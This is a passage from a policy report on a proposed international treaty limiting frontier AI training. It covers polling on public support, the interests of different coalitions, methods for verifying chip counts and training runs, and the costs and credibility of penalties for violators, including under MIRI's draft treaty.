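| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% support, 16% oppose |
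| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI before it is provably safe and controllable | 64% say no, including 30% who would never develop it |
| Fox News (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Fox News (Balara) | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Coordinate AI rules with other countries, or act independently | 51% to 49%; six in ten Democrats would coordinate, six in ten Republicans would not |
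| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Support or oppose coordinating standards with allies | 55% to 26%; Democrats 55% in favour, Republicans 49% |

Large majorities favor caution, but only small ones favor cooperation. The May result is a tie, given the three-point margin of error, and the last question covers only cooperation with allies, not with China. These figures would not support a president's claim to a mandate for a treaty with Beijing. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports bipartisan support for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, but that treaty would not cover AI training.

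### What people would give up

The polling company Change Research has come closest to asking about a real sacrifice. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But in the company's March 2025 poll, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

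*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the US policy institute RAND, reports the same pair of wishes in a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Asked to rate several aims from one to ten, 78% of respondents gave at least six to oversight of the most capable systems, and 72% did so for American leadership in AI. At least half (78 + 72 − 100) therefore wanted both. A common speed limit would give them oversight and let the United States stay ahead, but it is also the version of a regime that China has most reason to refuse.

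Voters are much less willing to offer China concessions to join, and the obvious one, access to AI chips, is unpopular. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters in May, 58% wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, including 50% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans. Only 9% would sell China the most advanced ones. The poll's sponsor, a conservative think tank, wants a complete ban, but the question gave arguments for both sides. Voters do support a deal with China in general. In the same poll, 66% wanted Trump to seek one with Xi that increased economic cooperation, and only 12% preferred a hard line. Nobody asked whether voters would sell the chips in exchange for a verified limit on Chinese training, which might get a different answer.

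Even people who work on national security have doubts about racing regardless of the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the most they would tolerate for global leadership. Those whose estimate exactly equals that limit might still choose to race. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

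Pollsters have hardly studied the other burdens of a binding regime. In 2025 and 2026, they do not appear to have asked whether people would accept foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres, economic sanctions against a violator, or military force against an illegal training run. They have also not given respondents a figure for lost growth or compared support with and without China's participation. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but it did not specify who would hold the switch. Support would probably fall a lot if an international agency with Chinese staff held it.

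In 2013 the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published an experiment in which people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States chose between imaginary climate agreements. The agreements differed at random in their cost to households, the number of countries taking part and the penalties for violators. Support fell steeply as the cost rose, and was higher when more countries took part. If people view AI treaties similarly, one that includes China would be considerably more popular than one that does not, and polls that don't mention cost overstate support for both.

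The closest experiment on AI dates from 2018, when researchers gave some Americans a short message about competition with China before asking about AI policy. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of the messages had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. A written warning is much weaker than a real campaign with an opposing side, though, and the public knew far less about AI then.

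### How the question changes the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, likely voters chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, they rejected the ban by 66% to 21%.

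In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is close to a ban, yet it got four times as much support as the ban did when standards were the alternative. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially when agreeing requires nothing of them. Verasight's finding of 67% support for a pause has a similar weakness, because respondents had no milder option to choose.

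Mandatory standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, so a majority prefers them to either extreme. If a company or a president offers independent testing, advocates of a training cap may therefore lose much of the apparent support for a halt, including from people who sincerely said they wanted one. Similarly, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI safety rules and job protections.

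Sponsors can make these problems worse when they present results. In a release about its 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development. Only 64% wanted to wait until superintelligence was safe or never build it, so the 95% includes many people who did not say they opposed a race. The AI Policy Institute's heading for its Republican results was that every oversight measure "clears 65%", but in its own figures 61% of Republicans supported government-led standards and 49% supported coordination with allies. American Compass reported in its summary that 54% think winning the AI race is important, but its chart gives 50%.

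Another reason for caution is that many people have not thought much about who should control AI. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust to manage and operate advanced systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, the most popular choices were partnerships between countries or between government and companies. This is encouraging for an international body, but it falls far short of consent to inspections.

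Differences by age suggest that these views are not settled. In December 2025, when Fox News asked about careful development versus keeping ahead of China, voters under 30 were more cautious than those over 65. In May 2026, when it asked about the public interest versus innovation, the younger group was less cautious, with 66% choosing the public interest, compared with 88% of the oldest voters. The two questions probably brought different things to mind, though young people might have changed their views in those five months.

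Neither party has much of an advantage on AI that it could use to guide such voters. AP-NORC found that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The two parties' voters agree now, but that might not last long once a treaty existed, because party leaders would take sides and many voters would follow them.

### Opinion in Britain, China and elsewhere

In early 2025, the campaign group ControlAI worked with the polling company YouGov to survey British adults. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) reports that, of 2,344 adults, 60% favoured banning the development of smarter-than-human models and 87% supported laws requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured halting the "quick" development of superintelligence. Some of the 13-point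 difference may come from people who object more to the speed of development than to superintelligence itself.

The best comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Each regulation put safety or innovation first, relied on government or on companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

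Proposals that put safety first won about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. If the design paired proposals at random, half of the pairs did not differ on this feature, so the split among the rest was nearer 62 to 38. That is still much closer than in *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll that asked American likely voters directly, which makes it easy to give the respectable answer. They chose safety over innovation by 76% to 12%.

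The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as strong, and it was missing in the two countries a treaty would most need. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The Chinese preference for safety was also too small to be statistically significant, although support for regulating AI in general was among the highest in China. This suggests that Xi would face little public pressure to sign an international limit, even if public pressure worked in China as it does in a democracy.

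The researchers found that people wanted international rules more for military AI than for AI at work or in policing. A regime that governments presented as a way to prevent war might therefore win more public support than one about economic competition. But the experiment did not vary inspection, sanctions, force or China's membership, so it measured support for international rules but not for the parts that would make them binding.

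### Unions and opponents of data centres

Workers have a strong reason to want slower AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut the number of jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten Britons expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

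Unions have mostly responded with demands that employers and national governments could meet without an agreement with China. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, launched a campaign for worker training, bargaining rights over new technology, and protection from AI that monitors or dismisses workers. Hollywood writers won a contract in 2023 that stops studios from making them use AI. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on port automation after a strike in 2024.

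A training cap might not help with the threat some workers fear most. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. The Teamsters union has repeatedly sought a California law that would require a human driver in heavy trucks. MIRI's draft treaty, one of the strictest AI treaties yet written, would exempt self-driving vehicles from its research ban, so drivers could still lose their jobs to automation if it took effect.

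Unions also disagree with each other about AI. The American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 for an academy to train teachers to use AI. Electricians and other construction workers build data centres, and their unions have often supported new ones. A regime that left large clusters idle would mean less work for their members, and these unions would want something in return for supporting it.

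Local opponents have been more successful at stopping AI projects than any other group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March and found that 49% opposed a new data centre in their area and 21% supported one. The research project Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents mainly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and most want to keep the building out of their own county. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups went further and asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres.

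Local refusals are a poor substitute for a global limit because developers can build elsewhere. When Tucson's council rejected a large data center project in August 2025, the developer pursued it on land outside the city. If opponents won everywhere in the United States, some projects would move to the Gulf states, where American officials would find it harder to inspect them. Such refusals would slow frontier training for a while, but would not give any other country a reason to slow down.

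### Churches, safety campaigners and their opponents

The Catholic Church has asked for a global regime more directly than almost any other large organisation. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty to regulate the development and use of AI. He was concerned about weapons, surveillance and inequality as well as the technology itself, and he did not propose a limit on compute. The American evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in May 2025 supporting powerful AI tools that cure diseases but opposing autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody can control. Their limit is clearer than the Pope's, and they have more influence on Trump, but they did not make that limit conditional on a treaty.

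The broadest coalition so far formed around the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists among the statement's signers Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the former military chief Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. The statement sets no FLOP threshold and includes no inspectors or penalties, which probably made it easier to sign. It also requires "strong public buy-in" before the ban is lifted but doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree, and Americans might consent while Indians refused.

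Safety campaigners are the only groups that put a global limit first. PauseAI, a volunteer network founded in 2023, wants a treaty that pauses training of the most powerful general systems. *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, Woolley's petition to the British government, asks for a worldwide ban and an agreed safe path for advanced AI. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition, since no state benefits if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). Governments do share an interest in avoiding that outcome, but they disagree about whether the next model would cause it, and a state that expects to keep control has no reason to think it would lose out.

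Consumer groups tend to work on domestic rules rather than a global regime. Public Citizen (2026) published a polling memo in April to defend the right of American states to pass AI laws. Nearly three in five likely voters wanted states to keep that right. Keeping it would give Americans more protection from products sold to them, but state laws cannot bind other countries.

Those who want faster development also have a moral argument. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and many patients waiting for a treatment would agree. The argument is strongest against a halt lasting decades, and much weaker against a delay of two or three months or a cap that leaves existing medical tools in use.

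### One treaty for different grievances

Voters, workers and campaign groups can support a treaty for different reasons, but they all need to support the same text. A training cap would give each group something different, and most of them could get what they care about without one.

| Group | What a training cap would do for it | What might satisfy it without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Delay more capable automation, but leave existing models in use | Job guarantees and a say over new technology |
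| Opponents of data centres | Reduce the need for some new sites | A refused permit, or lower electricity bills |
| Churches | Restrain part of what worries them | Rules on weapons, surveillance and work |
| Safety campaigners | Most of what they want | Little, for those who fear losing control |

The campaign against nuclear testing is a warning that a partial treaty can weaken public pressure for a stronger one. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some Americans wanted to end the arms race, but many more were afraid of radioactive fallout in their children's milk. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19. The treaty dealt with most of the fallout, and much of the movement then dissolved. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

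Safety campaigners who rely on anger about electricity bills or jobs face the same danger. A company can offer to pay for its own power, and Congress can pass a retraining programme, without anyone training a smaller model. People worried about bills or jobs would then have good reason to stop supporting the campaign.

Some details of a treaty could turn allies against each other. MIRI's draft would gather most of the world's AI chips in monitored data centres, which would help inspectors but be unwelcome to people living nearby. A moratorium on new data centres would please those residents but lose the support of construction unions. Benanti and Rice might accept foreign inspectors, but Bannon's supporters would probably see them as a surrender of sovereignty.

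The treaty should therefore contain only a limit, a way to check compliance and a penalty for violations. The other demands should go into the American law that puts the treaty into effect, which Congress would need to pass anyway. That law could include money for displaced workers and rules on who pays for electricity, neither of which requires China's consent. Unions and local campaigners would then have a reason to support the limit even if they cared little about superintelligence, as long as the benefits took effect only when the treaty did. If the benefits came first, a large part of the coalition would already have what it wanted.

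## What inspections cost and reveal

Inspections help a state trust that its rivals are complying, but they also let those rivals into its own data centres. Money is probably a smaller part of I, the cost of inspection in the inequality for joining, than what foreign inspectors could learn about companies' methods, the armed forces and private customers while they look for an illegal training run.

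Two studies cover most of the available methods. One of them, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), assumes that the violator is a rich state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Its goal is verification that makes violations many times harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A 100-day run would then take over 27 years.

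Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews as well as earlier research. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips, called network taps
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

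According to the paper, a state could probably get round the three technical methods until engineers have solved a long list of problems. The other three rely on people and need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to keep a secret.

### Counting chips

An inventory starts with each state declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors then check a sample. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a registry could be ready in less than a year. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

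Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. They expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Governments can also look for hidden clusters by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller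 ones. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state deliberately hides it.

A high cap on training compute is much easier to verify than a low one. The 23,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP draw some 23 megawatts, so satellites have a good chance of spotting the site unless someone has disguised it. The 230 H100s that could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time draw a quarter of a megawatt, an ordinary load for a commercial building. Under a cap that low, inspectors would have to count nearly every chip at the start, because they would be unlikely to find a hidden cluster later.

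A full inventory would reveal where the other 85% of the chips are, including those that serve armed forces and intelligence agencies. China would have an additional reason to object, because a Chinese company that had bought smuggled Nvidia chips would have to admit it and might expose its supplier. Beijing would probably want an amnesty before it declared the smuggled chips.

### Inspections and records of use

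*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and are not continuous. Cameras and guarded exits could keep a site under constant watch. Scher and Thiergart thought joint monitoring of a site's perimeter could be ready within two years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. Under it, Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of a plant that had made missile motors, while Americans did the same at a factory in Russia.

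A chip, unlike a banned missile, is illegal only if someone uses it for a prohibited computation, so inspectors need records of its use. The operator would keep these records, and the inspectors would repeat some of the recorded work on other computers to see whether the results matched.

Inspectors would have to repeat only a little of the logged computation. Suppose they choose 69 equal blocks of logged chip time at random, and that repeating the work in a false entry always exposes it. If 5% of the entries are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^69, or 97%. A violator who wanted an even chance of escaping detection could falsify only 1% of the log. A secret training run limited to that 1% of the cluster's chip time would take 100 times as long as a run on the whole cluster, which is roughly the slowdown Scher and Thiergart aim for. The calculation applies only to chips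 that inspectors know about.

Repeating the work is also the most revealing method, because it requires the operator's code, training data and models, and perhaps its customers' conversations. Scher and Thiergart warn that this could be among the most sensitive information a government has. They propose using a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether an entry was correct. Baker and colleagues list building such data centres among the remaining challenges.

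Enforcing limits on the connections between chips would reveal much less, because inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. The links between groups would be fast enough to deliver text to users but too slow for the groups to train a large model together. However, the limits might also prevent the owner from running services that handle images or video.

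These limits also work better with a high cap. At half speed, one group of 128 H100s would need about 50 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only six months to reach 10^24.

### Monitoring devices

Devices attached to AI chips could replace some inspectors. One design puts a small secure processor beside each chip, in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Building equally strong security into the chips themselves might take three to five years.

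Progress since then has been modest. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in August 2026, the company was building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing was letting a government-funded team attack similar mechanisms on racks of H100s. Amodo builds this hardware and has an interest in promoting it, so its account probably doesn't understate the field's progress. Estimates of two or three years should therefore count from the day a government starts paying for the work.

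Both sides would also have to believe that the devices contain no back doors, and China has already accused Nvidia of putting them in its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic that avoids part of this problem. The method supplies raw evidence of what the chips did, and inspectors would need other methods to decide whether that was legal. The two countries could also develop the technology together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to organise research that both governments could trust.

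### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission, and governments already pay for them. They are most useful against sites that a state has not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that Iran had accepted inspections of its declared nuclear sites since the 1970s, but its secret programme came to light only in 2002. But an agency may be unable to convince other members of the regime without revealing its source.

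Staff can report violations that satellites would not detect. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 10 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 26%, and if 50 people know, it is 78%. A government would choose loyal people, so the real figures would be lower, but a large run is still harder to keep secret than a small one.

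Whistleblowers have some legal protection at home. The EU, for instance, protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. Someone who tells foreign inspectors about a secret government project is in far greater danger. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Scher and colleagues suggest that states may need a further agreement that legally defines punishment for AI whistleblowing as persecution, which would help whistleblowers get asylum.

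Reports and interviews can also expose trade secrets and private lives. Baker and colleagues propose keeping reports confidential and limiting them to narrow subjects, and they warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. The danger is greatest under a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft, because enforcing it means tracking where thousands of scientists work and what they work on.

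### Who pays

The two international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites together spend roughly €250 million a year on inspections and related work, about an eighth of the cost of the chips for one frontier training run. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention share the cost of inspecting chemical plants, while a state that declares chemical weapons pays for inspections of those weapons. An AI treaty could divide costs similarly, with members paying for the inspectors and companies paying for the monitoring equipment in their own buildings.

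| Method | Most sensitive thing it exposes | Who would probably pay | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Military sites and smuggled chips | Chipmakers and owners | Under a year for a registry |
| Data-centre inspection | Layout, capacity and customers | Members, through a shared budget | Now; under two years for constant monitoring |
| Records and repeated work | Code, models and personal data | Operators for records, members for a trusted site | Records soon; a trusted site does not yet exist |
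| Monitoring devices | Timing and type of work | Data-centre owners, who would want compensation | Two to three years for add-ons, more for new chips |
| Intelligence gathering | Whatever the agency finds | Each government | Now |
| Whistleblower protection | Trade secrets and staff identities | Members | Now, where the law allows it |

The biggest expense might be lost computing power. To repeat 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster, inspectors would need about 1,000 chips of their own, worth roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. Limits on connections could cost much more if they stopped the owner from selling a popular service.

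### Confidence against secrecy

States rarely agree to control arms. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security.

The size of that gap is partly a political choice. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

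Daley thinks someone checking whether a training run stays below a threshold could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even summaries can reveal a good deal, because a series of them shows when a company runs its experiments and how often its machines fail. Better AI will extract more information from the same records years later.

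A state that fears espionage may restrict what inspectors see. The other side may then become more suspicious and ask for more access, which confirms the first state's fears. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that improve monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach if they also improve espionage.

Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. A more modest solution is to only count chips and check cables. These checks reveal very little about how a company trains its models, which is what American developers most want to hide. They do reveal the location of China's chips to its rivals, so Beijing would find even this uncomfortable. If the cap were high, these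 two checks might be enough, and the parties could postpone the argument about access to code.

NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, makes a more basic objection, that counting and capping is a method for weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a treaty that tries to balance military power, but it matters less for a treaty on frontier training, which only has to detect very large runs. However, Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by reasoning for longer before they answer, so even perfect verification of training would cover less of the danger over time.

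### Military exemptions

Armed forces will ask for an exemption, and they will probably be hard to refuse. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Exemptions of this kind are common. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons can withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines. But an exemption does not guarantee support. The United States obtained one for some military fuel use in the Kyoto climate negotiations but never ratified the protocol.

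In a training treaty, the exemption could easily cover more than the rule does. If the United States has 72% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips and each performs like an H100, exempting 1% of the American share would leave about 145,000 chips outside the treaty. At half speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 days. A developer could also train its next model under a defence contract. The United States and China would each assume that the other was doing this.

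A narrower exemption would cover military use of existing models but not the training of new ones. A defence ministry could run any permitted model on small, separate groups of chips. Inspectors would count the chips and check the connections, perhaps with the equipment under covers, and would never see the software. The ministry would still have to reveal roughly where its chips are and how many it has. Many generals would dislike disclosing this, but it is a small concession compared with letting a rival train without limit.

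### Chemical plants and biotechnology laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how much the inspected industry's attitude can matter. American chemical companies advised the treaty's negotiators for years and let governments rehearse inspections at working plants. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds that the companies had first pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. A plant may, for example, cover sensitive equipment during some visits. The companies also stood to lose money if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. Their trade association put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year.

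To protect secrets, American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. A member of the convention can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of almost any site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues copied the challenge inspection provision for their draft.

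The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. American drug and biotechnology companies resisted because a visitor might learn about the microbes and processes their products depended on. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. The companies' resistance was only part of the reason the protocol failed, since governments also disagreed about export controls.

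Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and explain such differences by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the two uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspectors need to see a lot and learn too much, so agreements nearly always fail. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" and place modern biotechnology in it. Chemical weapons had a narrow military role, so a visit to a chemical plant gave away little about the rest of a country's forces.

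AI developers resemble the biotechnology companies more than the chemical companies. Their most valuable secrets are methods, which inspectors with access to code would see. The same clusters can also serve businesses, spies and soldiers. The chemical companies had an easier choice too, because the treaty banned weapons they did not sell, while a training cap would ban a developer's next product.

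The AI companies' conduct mostly supports the comparison. Anthropic let in METR's evaluators but cut most of the best evidence from their report. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. They did not reach an agreement, even though such tests would have revealed far less than an inspection. But both companies have asked for outside checks, which the biotechnology companies never did.

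Chipmakers and cloud companies are closer to the chemical industry. They have a few large sites, and an inspector can count their machines without learning how anyone trains a model. Daley therefore places frontier computing between missiles and biotechnology. Inspections would be more like visits to a chemical plant if the treaty set a high cap and relied on counting chips, but a low cap that required access to code would raise the same problems as the biological protocol.

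Governments cannot simply extend the chemical inspectors' powers to AI. The organisation that runs those inspections wants AI companies to work with it on models that could help design toxic chemicals, but Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* notes that the organisation cannot make them disclose their safety tests. AI companies could still copy the chemical industry's practice inspections without waiting for a treaty. A developer and a cloud company could invite a mock inspection of one cluster. A second team would then try to work out the developer's secrets from what the inspectors took away.

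## What members would risk to punish a violator

Inspectors can report a banned training run, but the other members have to punish it. Every penalty also harms or endangers the members that impose it, from lost chip sales to the danger of nuclear war, so a government tempted to cheat will ask which penalties they would really impose. The table starts with the penalty that carries the least loss or risk for them.

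| Penalty | Who must act | Who is hurt | What could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privileges | The regime's council | The violator's developers and their customers | The violator expels inspectors |
| Chip ban | The few countries that make advanced chips and equipment | The violator, and the chipmakers that lose a customer | Smuggling, or a counter-ban on materials such as rare earths |
| Wider sanctions | Most of the violator's trading partners | Its population, and the partners' exporters and consumers | A trade war |
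| Sabotage | One state with a capable intelligence agency | The data centre's owner and customers | Attacks on the saboteur's own data centres or power grid |
| Military force | One state that is willing to fight | People at or near the site, and everyone who relies on it | A war, possibly a nuclear one |

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the executive council could demand extra monitoring or make a violator hand over chips. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and Scher and colleagues also want the council to be able to disable chips remotely. The other members would lose very little by doing this. But the violator would still control the building that houses the chips, so it could keep inspectors out and try to disconnect the remote shutoff.

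A chip ban is harder to evade but too slow to stop a training run already under way. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a state that cannot replace them gradually falls behind, as MIRI points out in a LessWrong post on states outside the treaty. Members could act faster against a violator that rents chips in their data centres, by cutting off its access.

### When a threat is believable

A threat to punish a violator is credible if members would still find it worthwhile to carry out after the violation. By then the threat has failed to deter that violation, so members can consider only whether the penalty would leave them better off from then on.

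In the units of the earlier examples, a member loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, so a violation that adds three percentage points of risk is an expected loss of 30. A chip ban that ends the violation at a loss of 10 is worthwhile. A military strike with a 10% chance of starting a war, in which the member would lose 500, has an expected loss of 50. The members would be better off tolerating the violation than striking, and the violator knows this. The threat of a strike becomes credible only if the violation adds more than five percentage points of risk.

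These figures assume that the penalty removes all of the added risk. If it removes only part, it is worthwhile when

share of the added risk removed × added risk × 1,000 > cost of the penalty

If the violator already owns most of the chips it needs, a ban might remove only a quarter of the danger. The ban would then be worth 7.5, less than its cost of 10. A strike that removed half the danger would be worthwhile only against a violation that added more than ten points.

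Members might also punish one violator to discourage the next. If leaving the first violation unpunished would raise the chance of a second, equally dangerous one by 50 percentage points, deterrence adds 15 to the value of the strike, bringing it to 45, still slightly below its cost.

A violator can stay below the threshold for a strike by cheating in small steps. Five violations that each add one point of risk are together as dangerous as one that adds five, but none of the five would justify a strike by itself. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes how a country could use such "salami-slicing" by gradually enlarging its clusters and training runs.

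Wider sanctions need so many participants that they are less credible than their cost suggests. If 20 equally important trading partners must act to produce a benefit of 30, each contributes 1.5. A partner that would lose 2 in trade would rather leave the sanctions to the others. One willing state can carry out sabotage or use force alone, but it bears most of the risk.

Governments would also disagree about the danger. One that thinks the violation adds half a point of risk values stopping it at 5, and would not give up 10 for a chip ban. The violator may be the least worried. Scher (2025) pointed out in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would destroy the state that built it. Members would not need to threaten a government that believed this, so penalties matter most against governments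 that expect to keep control of what they build.

### What the MIRI draft allows

The draft's deadlines are meant to settle accusations quickly. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then finds a violation, it can order the measures described above, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Measures against a violator include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Members can target any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is breaking the rules, or is about to, in order to build superintelligence. They may skip milder measures, such as sanctions, only in an emergency. They may not use an attack to take territory or change a government, and they must publicly explain what they are attacking and what would make them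 stop.

A single member can attack a violator without the council's approval, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. This prevents a deadlock while a dangerous training run continues, but it also means that only one government has to find the evidence convincing, and that government may have other reasons to want the attack. The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That legal basis is weak because the Charter refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one.

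Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. This is probably the least credible promise in the draft, because a government whose data centres had just been destroyed would have to keep it while its public demanded revenge.

Scher and colleagues admit that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to be explicit because a clear threat deters better and because the text can then limit the use of force. They are probably right about the limits, but opponents could say that the explicit text authorised China to bomb Virginia, which would cost the treaty votes in the US Senate.

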